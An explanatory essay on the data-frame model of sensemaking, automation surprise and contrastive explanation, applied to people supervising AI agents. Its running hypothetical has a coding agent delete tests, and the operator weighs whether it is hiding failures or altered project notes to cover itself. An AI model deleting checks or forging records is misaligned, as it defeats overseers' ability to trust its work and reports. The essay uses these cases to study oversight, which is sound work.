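# The data-frame model of sensemaking and how people understand automated agents

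## Operators, automated agents and surprise

The data-frame model, from cognitive psychology, describes how people come to understand a situation and what they do when it stops making sense. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people think on the job, developed it with colleagues in the early 2000s during research for the U.S. Army. Aviation researchers later applied it to pilots confused by their automated systems. People who supervise AI systems face much the same difficulty, and researchers have since drawn on theories of this kind to study what explanations these systems should give.

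An automated agent is a machine that selects and carries out actions on a person's behalf, such as an autopilot or a warehouse robot. The term also covers newer AI agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers connect these models to software tools so that they can search files, run code or send messages to complete a task. The operator is the person who supervises the agent and can intervene. Operators need not be specialists; a driver using cruise control is one. They set up the task, watch, and step in when something goes wrong, but no longer perform each action themselves. They therefore have to understand the agent well enough to tell when to step in.

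### Automation surprise

A driver on a motorway sets her adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows for traffic ahead, to 110 kilometres an hour. She comes up behind a lorry doing 80, and the car slows to match it and stays at that speed for ten minutes. When she takes an exit and the lorry stays on the motorway, the lane ahead is empty, so the car accelerates into the bend. The system is working correctly and returning to the speed she set, but she had come to think of the car as one that was doing 80.

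Her experience is a surprise in the technical sense, a mismatch between what she expected and what she observes. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle, a more physiological reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Either can happen without the other. A loud noise can startle someone who knew it was coming, and an event that unfolds slowly can surprise someone without startling them.

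Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, defines an automation surprise as a case in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. He makes the idea exact by describing the real system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and describing the operator's mental model, the internal picture of how the machine works, in the same way. A computer can then search for any sequence of events on which the two descriptions differ. In the motorway case, the real system has one state for holding a speed and another for following a vehicle, and when that vehicle disappears, the system returns to holding a speed. The driver's model no longer includes that last rule. Under this definition, neither the machine nor the driver is necessarily at fault, and changing either the machine or what the driver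 knows could remove the mismatch.

Much of the early evidence came from airliners. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots to describe how an automation surprise develops. It starts when the crew misunderstand what the automation will do. This can happen because a pilot enters an instruction that would have been right in another mode (a mode is one of the machine's configurations, and the same input can have different effects in different modes). It can also happen because the system changes mode by itself, based on earlier inputs, its internal logic and sensor readings. The crew don't notice the misunderstanding until later, when the aircraft does something they didn't expect, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent or climbing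 through the altitude at which it should have levelled off.

That delay is dangerous because it may leave crews too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered the gap from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays that showed the automation's state. The cruise control meets the three conditions that they judged riskiest in combination: it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users have incomplete mental models, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future activity.

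Most automation surprises end harmlessly. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that they experienced an average of about three a year each, fewer than one in ten of which involved an undesired aircraft state. The concern is the rare surprise that ends badly. Woods and Sarter describe "going sour" accidents, in which a series of small misjudgements by crew and automation together turns a minor, recoverable event into a serious one.

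Researchers disagree about why automation surprises operators. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) compares two views. In the first, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey developed, operators trust the machine too much, stop checking it, and so miss the signs of a problem. In the second, operators may look directly at the signs but, given their current understanding, consider them unimportant until the discrepancy between the two grows too large to overlook. More vigilance would help in the first case but might not in the second, because operators might only watch the wrong things more closely.

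### Why operators work from partial understanding

Pilots cannot be taught exactly how a modern airliner works, so training of that kind cannot prevent these problems. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) regard pilots' understanding of cockpit processes as inherently incomplete, because the system logic is complex and the feedback opaque. Pilots rely on simplified models, which mostly does no harm because procedures and checklists cover ordinary variations and single failures. Difficulties arise when several disturbances combine in a way that no checklist covers.

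Limited money and training time are part of the problem. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the training schedule allowed. Airlines therefore taught a set of "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, but airlines disagreed about which modes were basic.

More training would not close the gap entirely, though. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, the report of the Army project that produced the data-frame model, conclude that a comprehensive mental model of a complex, open system is unrealistic even for experts. Experts instead rely on local connections between causes and effects, rules of thumb and familiar patterns of cues, and assemble these fragments into a makeshift model when a situation calls for one. An expert has more fragments than a novice and links them better. The fragments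 may also be tied to the setting in which a person learned them. Rankin and colleagues cite an experiment by Casner and others in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in a familiar training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in another context.

If operators can know only part of how a system works, it matters which part they know. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots can do without the engineering details but must know how the system gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is trying to achieve. This knowledge is only a framework and is not sufficient by itself. The motorway driver could have passed a test on all three points, but she did not know which target the car was pursuing at that moment.

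### Sensemaking

Sensemaking is the effort to understand a situation, and it usually begins when something does not fit what a person expected. A reference article from EBSCO traces the term to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who used it in the mid-1960s when studying how people interpret everyday life. Most researchers associate it with the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who included the concept in a 1969 book and treated it fully in a second, *Sensemaking in organizations* (1995). Weick argued there that people make sense of their situations retrospectively, and that this activity shapes how organisations behave. In his account, surprise triggers sensemaking. Maitlis and Christianson (2014), in a review also titled *Sensemaking in Organizations*, define the trigger slightly more broadly, including events that are novel, ambiguous or confusing as well as those that plainly violate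 expectations.

One of Weick's seven properties of sensemaking is that plausibility matters more to people than accuracy. They want an account good enough to let them get on with what they were doing. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) apply this to AI systems and propose that someone who has a plausible explanation of a system's output will not be inclined to look for the accurate one. They derive this claim from theory rather than from an experiment.

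Weick studied sensemaking in organisations, and Klein's group applied the concept to the mind of one person, which Sieck and colleagues remark nobody had yet worked out from a cognitive perspective. In the group's data-frame model, a frame is the story, map, script or plan through which a person currently explains a situation, and data are the observations that person picks out of it. People fit data into a frame, but the frame also affects which observations they pick out and how they interpret them. The driver's frame was something like "the car is keeping to 80", so the lorry's staying on the motorway hardly counted as an observation. If the driver had understood that the car was heading for 110 and only the lorry was holding it back, it would have been the most important thing in view. Much of the model concerns how people respond to an observation that conflicts with their frame. Responses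 range from explaining the observation away to replacing the frame altogether, which is called reframing.

Situation awareness, the more familiar term in aviation safety, is the state of knowledge that a person has at a given moment and uses to predict what comes next. Sensemaking is the process of reaching that state. Rankin and colleagues object to the common verdict that a crew "lost" situation awareness, because it suggests inattention and leaves out how the crew's expectations had guided their search.

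### Explanations and observability

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Kaur and colleagues divide its methods into two groups. Some researchers build models simple enough to understand directly, such as decision trees. Others keep the complex model and explain its actions or outputs afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts a diagnosis. Two well-known tools, LIME and SHAP, can produce a chart of the symptoms that contributed most to that prediction. When an operator asks an AI agent why it deleted a file, the agent's written reply is also a post-hoc explanation, though it is produced very differently from a LIME or SHAP chart.

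Both answer a why-question, a request for the reason behind one action or output, often of the form "why this rather than that?" Such answers are useful, but Kaur and colleagues point out that the doctor's chart doesn't show whether the patient belongs to a group for which the model had little training data, or whether the other symptoms are fluctuating. A doctor who knew these things might judge the software differently in this case, and no improvement to the chart would supply that information. The earlier studies that Kaur and colleagues review give this concern some support. Both end-users and professionals who work with such models sometimes misjudged a model even when they had explanations, and access to explanation tools often led to over-trust.

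Woods and Sarter collected questions that pilots ask after an automation surprise. These include "Why did it do this?" but also what the machine is doing now, what it will do next, how it got into its present mode and how to make it stop. Most of these questions concern the machine's state over time, so the reason for one action would answer them only in part.

Another approach is to improve observability, the degree to which people can see an agent's state, intentions and difficulties as it works. Woods and Sarter define the term more technically, as the mental work needed to extract meaning from the available data, and they distinguish it from the mere presence of data. Cockpits of the 1990s indicated every mode change on the pilots' main display, yet one pilot told them that pilots could miss changes unless they stared at it. The moving map for horizontal navigation worked far better because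 pilots could see at a glance where the aircraft was heading. Woods and Sarter judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. A complete log of an AI agent's commands might do poorly on this test, because the operator still has to know which line to read.

Observability matters most when an agent is struggling. An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing without any outward sign until it reaches the limit of its authority. The crew must then take over an aircraft already in difficulty. A human co-pilot would have mentioned the extra effort. Woods and Sarter caution that seeing into a machine's reasoning does little to help an operator if the only way to influence the machine is to switch it off and do the job by hand.

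### The central question

Does an explanation after a surprise help the operator replace a wrong frame, or does it only account for the one surprising action?

Suppose the car in the earlier example had shown the message "lane ahead clear" as it sped up. The message is true, and it explains why the car sped up. The driver might infer that the car had been aiming for 110 all along. She has then reframed, and will expect the same thing next time a slow vehicle ahead changes lanes. Or she might decide that the sensor had briefly lost sight of the traffic, in which case she has taken in a correct explanation and kept her wrong frame. In both cases she could well say the message was helpful. To tell the cases apart, we would have to find out what she expects the car to do next, or what she now watches for.

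The question is hard to study because nobody can observe a frame directly. Researchers have to infer it from what people say, do or predict, and their methods have covered different parts of the problem.

Theory and collected cases describe what a change of frame would consist of and confirm that the pattern occurs outside the laboratory. They are weaker as tests, because researchers usually built the theory from similar cases. Some of the material behind the data-frame model was quite informal. Sieck and colleagues, for example, drew on 14 incidents in which members of their own firm got lost while driving.

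Scenario experiments offer more control. In one of the Army studies, participants read between 11 and 17 short situation reports, some of them irrelevant, and commented as they read. This let the researchers track how each person's interpretation changed and compare experts with novices. However, the participants were interpreting written reports of human events, not supervising a machine.

Interviews can show what a real surprise was like for the person involved, but they depend on memory and on people's willingness to describe their own confusion. Rankin and colleagues, who interviewed pilots, treat the accounts as approximate and use them to form hypotheses rather than draw quantitative conclusions. Surveys can estimate how common an experience is, but the answers still need interpreting. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63 per cent of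 the surprises they reported. The researchers read this as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are so reliable. That interpretation may be right, but it differs from what the pilots answered.

A simulator lets researchers present the same failure to every crew and, if they randomly assign crews to different training, find out whether the training made a difference. But pilots in a simulator generally expect something to go wrong, which makes them harder to surprise. Studies with AI systems come closest to the central question in one respect, because researchers can show people an actual explanation and measure what they understand afterwards. However, when the task is to judge a single prediction, as with the doctor's software, the result may not apply to someone supervising an agent for hours.

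A prototype can show that a design idea is buildable and reveal choices that a written principle obscures, such as how early a warning should come and how insistent it should be. But only a test with operators can show whether the design helps anyone change frames.

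## The data-frame model, step by step

### From four facets to six activities

The Army project started in June 2001 with a different model, the Framework for Observing, Comprehending, and Understanding Situations, or FOCUS. Klein's firm, Klein Associates, spent the first year testing it, found that it missed important parts of the process, and replaced it with the first data-frame model. The final report still had the name FOCUS in its title.

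That first version had four facets: representing the situation, elaborating the frame, corrupting the frame, and recovering from a corrupted understanding. Sieck and colleagues did not mean these as stages everyone passes through. Someone whose first interpretation holds up never corrupts the frame, and someone whose understanding goes badly wrong may never recover.

In the second year the team interviewed seven experienced officers and former officers. They also reread cases from older projects on fire commanders, neonatal nurses, naval combat teams and infantry leaders. Each researcher had to note where the model fitted the cases well and where it fitted badly. By the end of the year they had replaced the four facets with six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing frames, seeking a frame, and reframing.

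The team dropped the word "corrupting" while developing the model, which made the model easier to apply to events still in progress. A researcher can call a frame corrupted only after finding out that it was wrong, whereas a person can question or preserve a frame that later proves right. The change was incomplete, because most of what the final report lists under preserving is still some kind of mistake.

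The theory reached a wider audience through two articles. The second, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006), presented it to designers of intelligent systems as a general account grounded in observation. The *Data-Frame Theory* page on Gary Klein's website dates the theory's introduction to 2006, although the Army team had developed the model in the first year of its project. Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso, who had all worked on that project, gave a fuller account in a 2007 chapter.

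The number of parts in the model varies between publications. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, a business reader's guide to the 2007 chapter, divides much the same material into four cycles: fitting data and frame together, elaborating, preserving, and reframing. Comparing frames is part of reframing.

### Anchors and frames

One of the chapter's cases, which Commoncog reproduces, describes an officer called Captain B trying to work out why two Army helicopters had collided during a night exercise. At first he knew only that it had been dark, and he suspected that a pilot wearing night-vision goggles had drifted off course. Then he heard about bad weather and thought the crews had flown into cloud.

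His next explanation came from three new facts. The formation had stayed below the clouds, one helicopter had been carrying a load in a sling, and that helicopter had been flying at the back. He now thought the weight of the load had prevented the helicopter from slowing down in time. But this puzzled him, because the least agile aircraft should have been in front.

The wind had changed. In the original plan, the loaded helicopter led a straight approach. The new wind direction required a U-turn, which the crews had not rehearsed, and the loaded helicopter had to move to the back to still drop its load in the right place. The lead helicopter took the turn fast. The next two broke away because they could not turn safely at that speed or slow down with the loaded helicopter behind them. The loaded helicopter carried on and hit the leader.

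The darkness, the weather and the sling load were Captain B.'s anchors, the few early observations that bring a frame to mind. According to Sieck and colleagues, one or two anchors are enough to produce an initial frame, and people use three or four at most. Captain B. therefore had an explanation almost from the start, rather than forming one after he had collected the facts.

Once a person has a frame, it affects what the facts mean to them. *Klein et al*, Matuschak's reading notes on the chapter, gives the chapter's definition of a frame as "an explanatory structure that defines entities by describing their relationship to other entities". For example, the order of the helicopters would have meant little to someone who blamed the clouds, but for someone thinking about an aircraft that could not stop, it was the fact that most needed explaining.

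In a second case, during a Marine Corps exercise in the desert, a young sergeant watched an enemy tank drive along a trail and take cover, and he reported it to headquarters. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank. He knew that tanks seldom operate alone, so he looked at the places from which another could protect the first, and found a second tank. By repeating this reasoning, he located the rest of a camouflaged tank company and then its supply post. Sieck and colleagues conclude from such cases that people sample the available data and define it with the frames they have, so data are never simply given.

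The effort ends when the data and the frame fit each other. In the version Matuschak records, this means the frame explains every important observation and no important part of it is still vague. Commoncog adds that people usually feel satisfied at this point and turn to deciding what to do. Feeling satisfied does not prove that the frame is correct. Captain B., for example, could have stopped at the sling load if the order of the formation had not bothered him.

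### The six activities

The chapter also includes an experienced nurse's account that contains most of the six activities. She was looking after a premature baby who had been doing very well. At half past two the baby's mother came to hold her, and the nurse noticed the baby barely responded. When the nurse lifted the baby's arm, it fell straight back. By ten to four the baby's colour was changing, and at four there was undigested food in her stomach. By five she was grey, with blue rings around her eyes and more frequent pauses in her breathing. Laboratory tests later confirmed an infection.

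**Elaborating a frame** means adding detail to it while keeping its structure. People do this by looking for more data, inferring what they cannot see, and filling gaps they notice because of the frame. The general was elaborating when he searched for the second tank. Each discovery made his idea of a larger force more specific without contradicting it.

**Questioning a frame** starts with an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with what the frame leads a person to expect. The monitors and the baby's blood pressure were normal at half past two, so the limp arm was an anomaly only to someone who knew how this baby usually behaved. People can doubt a frame without having another to replace it.

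**Preserving a frame** means keeping it by explaining the anomaly away or giving it little weight. When the nurse found food in the baby's stomach, she thought the food might not have settled because the mother had been holding the baby. Later the staff gave the baby suppositories in case she was constipated. Each idea explained a symptom while still allowing that the baby was basically well. Sieck and colleagues call such an argument a knowledge shield. Both ideas were reasonable at the time, and the suppositories also worked as a test. The swelling in the baby's abdomen went down, but she was still grey and her breathing did not improve.

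Preserving turns into fixation when a person holds on to a wrong frame despite repeated evidence against it. The Army team saw this in lost drivers. A driver who is wrong about where she is will misidentify the next landmark to make it fit, and then use that landmark to identify the one after it. The researchers called this "bending the map".

According to Commoncog, fixation is hard to escape because a flawed anchor does more damage the earlier it comes, and because an observation that has anchored one frame is hard to reuse in another. Experts are supposed to escape fixation sooner than novices, but the Army project's experiments produced mixed evidence on this.

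**Comparing frames** means holding two or more at once and looking for observations that would tell them apart. In Commoncog's reading, the nurse already had a frame for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and developed it alongside "this baby is doing fine". She could not have used a checklist because the symptoms differ from one premature baby to another. Sieck and colleagues think a small set of related rival frames makes the search more efficient. A person choosing between two explanations knows which observations would separate them.

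People **seek a frame** when they have none that works. They look for new anchors and try to construct an explanation from what they know. Captain B. came close to this when his story about the sling load didn't explain the order of the formation.

**Reframing** replaces the current frame with another, and the data change with it. People find new anchors, recover observations they had discarded, and reinterpret others, and their goals may change too. Once the nurse saw the baby as infected, the limp arm and the undigested food became signs of one illness, and oxygen and blood tests mattered more than settling a feed.

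These activities have no fixed order. The Army team related them to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between assimilation, in which people fit new experience into their existing ideas, and accommodation, in which they change those ideas. Elaborating is close to assimilation, and reframing is close to accommodation.

### Frames built from fragments

The nurse had a ready-made frame for sepsis, but nobody has one for a collision caused by a sling load, a change of wind and an unrehearsed U-turn. Captain B. had to assemble a frame from fragments of causal knowledge, such as that a heavy load makes a helicopter harder to stop and that a loaded aircraft should therefore lead. Sieck and colleagues call the result a "just-in-time" mental model because people construct it for the situation in front of them rather than recalling it whole from memory.

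In this model, expertise therefore depends on a person's stock of frames and fragments, not on a special method of reasoning. The sergeant and the general could both draw inferences, but the general also knew how tank units position themselves. A larger stock also helps people understand new kinds of events, because they can combine familiar fragments in new ways.

The terms are less clearly defined than this suggests. In the Army report, fragments are the material from which people build a frame. In the chapter, according to Matuschak, a mental model is itself one kind of frame, alongside stories, maps and scripts. "Frame" can therefore mean anything from a single causal belief to an account of a whole accident, so two researchers counting the frames in one interview could easily disagree.

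### A formal version

Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025) state the model more exactly in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*. They write it as a procedure so that a person and an AI system can each contribute to the same steps, and they built a skin-cancer diagnosis prototype around it. They call data "evidence" and frames "hypotheses". At each moment *t*, the procedure runs as follows.

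1. **Evidence extraction.** A function *f* picks out evidence from the raw information *I* that is available, so that E = f(I). For a dermatologist, *I* might be a photograph of a mole and *E* its dark colour and irregular edge.
2. **Hypothesis retrieval.** A second function, *r*, takes the evidence and returns a set of hypotheses that might explain it, such as melanoma or a harmless mole.
3. **Scoring.** Each hypothesis *H* receives a score s(E, H) between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence.
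4. **Accepting or continuing.** If the highest score reaches the acceptance threshold, δ, the process stops with that hypothesis. If it does not, the person or the system extracts more evidence, retrieves more hypotheses, or does both, and then scores them again.

Each score measures how well a single hypothesis fits, so two rival hypotheses can both score well. The scores are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

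In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an operator has asked a coding agent to fix a bug in a program, and her threshold δ is 0.7. The agent opens the faulty file and starts editing it. Her frame, "it is repairing the code", scores 0.8, so she has no reason to look further.

Then the agent deletes three tests, which are short programs that check whether the main program works correctly. Repairing code does not normally involve deleting tests, so the score of her frame drops to 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.7, and she starts searching for rival frames. She thinks of two: "it is hiding failures", which scores 0.6, and "the tests are obsolete", which scores 0.5. Neither reaches the threshold, so she looks for more evidence and finds a project note that lists those three tests as obsolete. The first rival's score falls to 0.3 and the second's rises to 0.85, so she accepts the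 second.

| Event | "It is repairing the code" | "It is hiding failures" | "The tests are obsolete" | Result with δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits the faulty file | 0.8 | not considered | not considered | Accept the first frame |
| Agent deletes three tests | 0.4 | not considered | not considered | Search |
| Two rivals come to mind | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Search |
| Operator reads the project note | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.85 | Accept the third frame |

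The outcome depends heavily on the threshold, δ. If it had been 0.6, the operator would have accepted "it is hiding failures" as soon as she thought of it, and the procedure would have ended before she read the note. Zheng and colleagues give no rule for choosing δ. It would presumably depend on how much time she had and how serious a mistake would be.

### What the formula leaves out

The function that extracts evidence takes only the raw information as input, but in the data-frame model it would also need the current frame. Suppose the project note, with its list of obsolete tests, had been open in another window all along. The list would have been irrelevant to the operator while she thought the agent was repairing code. It would have become evidence only after the deletion, when she began to wonder whether anyone still needed the tests. In the formula, the note is simply new evidence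 that arrives at that point.

Zheng and colleagues allow the function to change over time, and users of their system can correct or add to the evidence. But nothing in the formula connects those changes to the person's hypothesis. The formula could easily use f(I, H) instead of f(I), so that the hypothesis influences the selection of the evidence that is supposed to test it. This is awkward in software, but Klein's group believe it is what people do.

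The formula also only adds new evidence and hypotheses to the old ones at each step. A person who is reframing may also drop observations that no longer matter or decide that an old one meant something else. A user can remove items through the prototype's interface, but the mathematics has no step for removing them.

The formula also omits preserving a frame. Our operator might have told herself that the agent was clearing the tests away and would write better ones after the repair. With this knowledge shield, "it is repairing the code" might still have scored 0.75, which is above the threshold, so she would not have started a search or read the note. The formula measures how well a frame explains the evidence, but it does not distinguish a frame that fits because it is right from one that fits because she has excused the observation that should have counted against it.

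The formula therefore can't be used to detect fixation, because a fixated operator and a well-informed one can produce the same high score. Telling them apart would require looking at which observations each operator had explained away, and how often.

### Does the model predict anything?

The model's list of activities includes both keeping a frame and giving it up, so it can fit almost anything a person does. If the operator ignores the deleted tests, she has preserved her frame. If she looks into them, she has questioned it, and if she changes her mind, she has reframed. The model has a label for each outcome but no rule for predicting which one will occur.

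Sieck and colleagues wrote that the six activities seemed necessary and sufficient to cover the sensemaking they had witnessed, but still needed more precise specification. The activities were also hard to tell apart in one experiment, where the team could distinguish only three of the six when coding participants' comments.

Klein and colleagues claimed in 2006 that the model yields testable, non-obvious hypotheses. Some of the statements above could certainly turn out to be false. For example, people might routinely use seven anchors, or recover as easily from an early bad anchor as from a late one. Experts might also reason by different methods from novices, and not just with richer material.

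The boldest claim challenges the common advice to keep an open mind and avoid settling on an explanation too early. According to a reader on Commoncog's forum, the chapter reports that people who followed this advice in the natural settings it examined did worse than the experts. It presents this, the reader says, as a falsifiable assertion that a single expert who worked that way would refute. That test works only if researchers identify the experts by their results beforehand. Otherwise they could dismiss any counterexample by deciding that the person was not an expert.

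These predictions all describe what people generally do. A designer of automated agents would like to know whether an operator who sees a particular anomaly will explain it away or start to doubt her frame. The model suggests factors that might affect this, such as how early the misleading anchor came and which other frames she knows. But it doesn't specify how much each one matters, so it can't yet predict a particular case.

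### Sensemaking spread across people and displays

Every frame in the examples so far has been in one person's head. In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber argue that this view of frames is often too narrow. In one of their cases, a military training exercise, an analyst had to identify enemy units from intercepted radio messages.

The analyst had a printed table of radio types, with the frequencies each could use and the level of command that used it. When a message came in, the analyst crossed out every radio that could not have sent it, and did the same with a table of call signs. This left a short list of possible levels of command. References to equipment in the messages then helped the analyst narrow this down to a particular unit.

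Radio operators intercepted messages for the analyst, and a direction finder worked out where they came from. The analyst reported to a supervisor, and the resulting priorities guided what the operators listened for next. The group's interpretation therefore affected which data it collected, just as the model describes for one person.

Attfield and colleagues treat the printed tables as physical frames, along with the report that a crime-scene examiner fills in. In their view, the report is itself a frame, not just an aid to elaborating one in her mind, and the examiner elaborates it by writing in its blank spaces.

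Sieck and colleagues would probably not accept that a display can be a frame. They warn designers that no analysis tool can transmit a frame directly to an analyst, because people always interpret a display through their own frames. If a display can be a frame, improving it can supply part of the operator's understanding. But if it can only provide data, the operator may still read a good display through the wrong frame, as the motorway driver might have done with "lane ahead clear".

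The exercise fits both descriptions. The analyst did much of the work by crossing out rows on paper, which supports Attfield and colleagues, but only someone trained to read the table could have done so. To choose between the descriptions, researchers would need a case in which people with the wrong frame correct it using only the display.

The other additions are easier to combine with the original model. Attfield and colleagues distinguish generic frames from instantiated ones, which someone has applied to the case at hand. "Coding agents sometimes delete tests to hide failures" is generic, and "this agent is hiding failures now" is instantiated. An operator can know the generic frame and still not think to apply it when it matters. Attfield and colleagues also point out that people often use several frames together. A lawyer reconstructing events at a company, for example, may need one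 frame for a long contract and another for a single meeting in a restaurant.

They also want more attention to values, because what people care about affects what they notice. The 2007 chapter touched on this with the example of a house fire. The fire commander watches the fire's intensity because of the danger to the crew, the arson investigator looks at the colour of the smoke, and the insurance investigator wants to know what can be saved.

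Finally, they argue that people may show their understanding in what they do without being able to put it into words. For example, a crime-scene examiner may turn a bottle under a torch until a fingerprint catches the light, adjusting both hands without conscious reasoning. This is a problem for research that relies on people thinking aloud, including much of the Army project.

Attfield and colleagues present these additions as a development of the data-frame model. They say the original does not require a single frame or limit thinking to one person's head. Their evidence consists largely of observational studies, many of them their own, and it illustrates the additions without testing whether they improve prediction. The model could become even harder to refute with more kinds of frame and more places to find them. One practical gain is that researchers can see a row crossed out on a sheet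 of paper, whereas they cannot see a frame in someone's head.

### A computer model of part of the process

Researchers can make a theory of thinking more exact by building a program that performs the task and comparing it with people. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013) did this in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, using ACT-R, a long-established system for simulating human thought. In ACT-R, memories become easier to retrieve the more often and the more recently the program has used them, and a set of rules determines what the program does next.

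The people and the program worked through six tasks with maps. In the first three, they saw a series of events, each belonging to a named group such as Aqua or Bromine, and then estimated the likelihood that a new event belonged to each group. In the last three, they received layers of intelligence and a handbook on how to use each one. For example, if the event fell inside a group's territory, that group became twice as likely as any other.

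The best answer can be calculated. Suppose the estimates for four groups are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the event turns out to be in the second group's territory. Doubling the second figure gives 40, 60, 20 and 10, which add up to 130. Dividing each by 130 gives new estimates of about 31, 46, 15 and 8 per cent.

Lebiere and colleagues measured bias as a departure from answers calculated in this way. Estimates that leaned too heavily towards one group showed confirmation bias, and estimates that stayed too even showed anchoring bias. (Anchoring bias means adjusting a first estimate too little. It is different from an anchor in the data-frame model, which is an observation that brings a frame to mind.) The program reproduced these two biases and two others, at about the strength found in people. The researchers had not programmed the biases in, and they first built the program before the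 data from one of the two groups of participants were available.

This is good evidence that ordinary features of memory can make people revise their beliefs too little or too much. It may explain part of what the data-frame model calls preserving, since a person who underweights new evidence will tend to keep her current frame. The sixth task also touches on how frames guide a search. The researchers let participants choose three of four layers to see, and could check whether participants favoured information that would confirm their leading guess.

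But in these tasks, participants only scored hypotheses they had been given. They knew the possible groups from the start, and the handbook specified what counted as evidence and what it meant. They did not have to find an anchor, assemble a frame from fragments or bring back an observation they had dismissed, and they could not conclude that the event belonged to a group not on the list.

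## Answering a why-question compared with changing a frame

A question can limit the possible answers, much as a fixed list of hypotheses does. An operator who asks a coding agent why it deleted some tests rather than fixing them has assumed that the tests were worth fixing, and a truthful answer may not correct her if she is wrong.

Researchers have described explanation both as answering a why-question and as part of sensemaking. In the sensemaking account, an answer is useful only if the person can use it to better understand the situation.

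### Fact and foil

The computer scientist Tim Miller presented the first account to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in the social sciences and philosophy. He divides explanation into two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, a person works out what caused an event, perhaps by comparing it with something that could have happened instead, and picks out a few of the causes. The causes they pick are the product. In the social process, one person passes this knowledge to another, generally so that the listener can understand why the event happened.

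A why-question is contrastive because it compares what happened with an alternative the asker has in mind. Its full form is "why P rather than Q?", where philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil out. When the motorway driver asks why her car sped up on the exit, she may mean "rather than staying at 80" or "rather than slowing down for the bend", and the two questions need different answers.

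Much of this comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The older covering-law model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, explained an event by deriving it from general laws and prior conditions. Lipton's difference condition is less demanding. It requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to give a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, a car sped up rather than staying at 80 because the lane ahead had emptied. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that showing the difference between the two cases is enough, without a full causal analysis.

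Two other philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, sorted explanatory questions into four types in 2002. An operator could ask all four about the coding agent:

- **A plain question:** why does this agent delete tests?
- **A contrast between properties:** why did it delete the tests rather than fix them?
- **A contrast between objects:** why did it delete these three tests but keep the others?
- **A contrast between times:** why did it delete the tests today when it left them alone yesterday?

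People ask the plain question when they want to understand something in general. The other three questions are contrastive and concern a particular case. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans* includes a study of the questions people ask about automated plans, and many of those questions were of this kind.

### What the question takes for granted

A contrastive answer can be short because it leaves out whatever the two cases have in common. This saves effort if the asker already understands the common part, but a wrong frame is often wrong about that part. The motorway driver had set her car to 110, and that setting was the same whether or not the lorry was in the way, so it is not a difference between speeding up and staying at 80. "Lane ahead clear" satisfies Lipton's condition and the set speed does not, even though the set speed is what she had lost track of.

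The coding agent's operator has a similar problem. She was considering three frames for the deleted tests, and each would lead her to a different foil.

| Operator's frame | Question she might ask | What she takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| It is repairing the code | Why delete the tests now rather than after the repair? | Deleting them is a step in the repair |
| It is hiding failures | Why delete the tests rather than report that they failed? | The failures revealed a real fault |
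| The tests are obsolete | Why delete the tests rather than archive them? | Nobody needs to run them again |

Suppose the agent truthfully replies that it deleted the tests "because the tests failed". This answer fits all three frames. An agent repairing the code might delete failing tests, intending to write better ones later. An agent hiding failures would also choose those tests. Obsolete tests tend to fail too, because the program no longer does what they check for. The operator has learned something about the deletion, but she will probably keep the frame she had. "Because the project notes list them as obsolete" is more helpful, since the first two frames give her no reason to expect such a list.

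Probabilities make the difference exact. Suppose she starts by giving "it is repairing the code" a probability of 30 per cent, "it is hiding failures" 40 per cent and "the tests are obsolete" 30 per cent (all the numbers in this example are invented). As in the map tasks, she multiplies each probability by the chance of getting the answer if that frame is true, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. If she would expect to hear "because the tests failed" nine times out of ten under every frame, she multiplies all three by 0.9, and rescaling returns them to 30, 40 and 30.

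Now suppose the agent mentions the notes and she finds the list in them. She puts the chance of this at 5 per cent if the agent is just repairing code, 10 per cent if it is hiding failures and 80 per cent if the tests are obsolete. Multiplying these by her earlier probabilities gives 1.5, 4 and 24, which rescale to about 5, 14 and 81 per cent.

The result depends on the agent being unable to edit the notes. If the agent could have added the list to cover itself, she would have to raise the 10 per cent. If she raised it to 80 per cent, "it is hiding failures" would become the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 56 per cent. The list itself and where it came from therefore help her choose more than the sentence in which the agent mentioned it.

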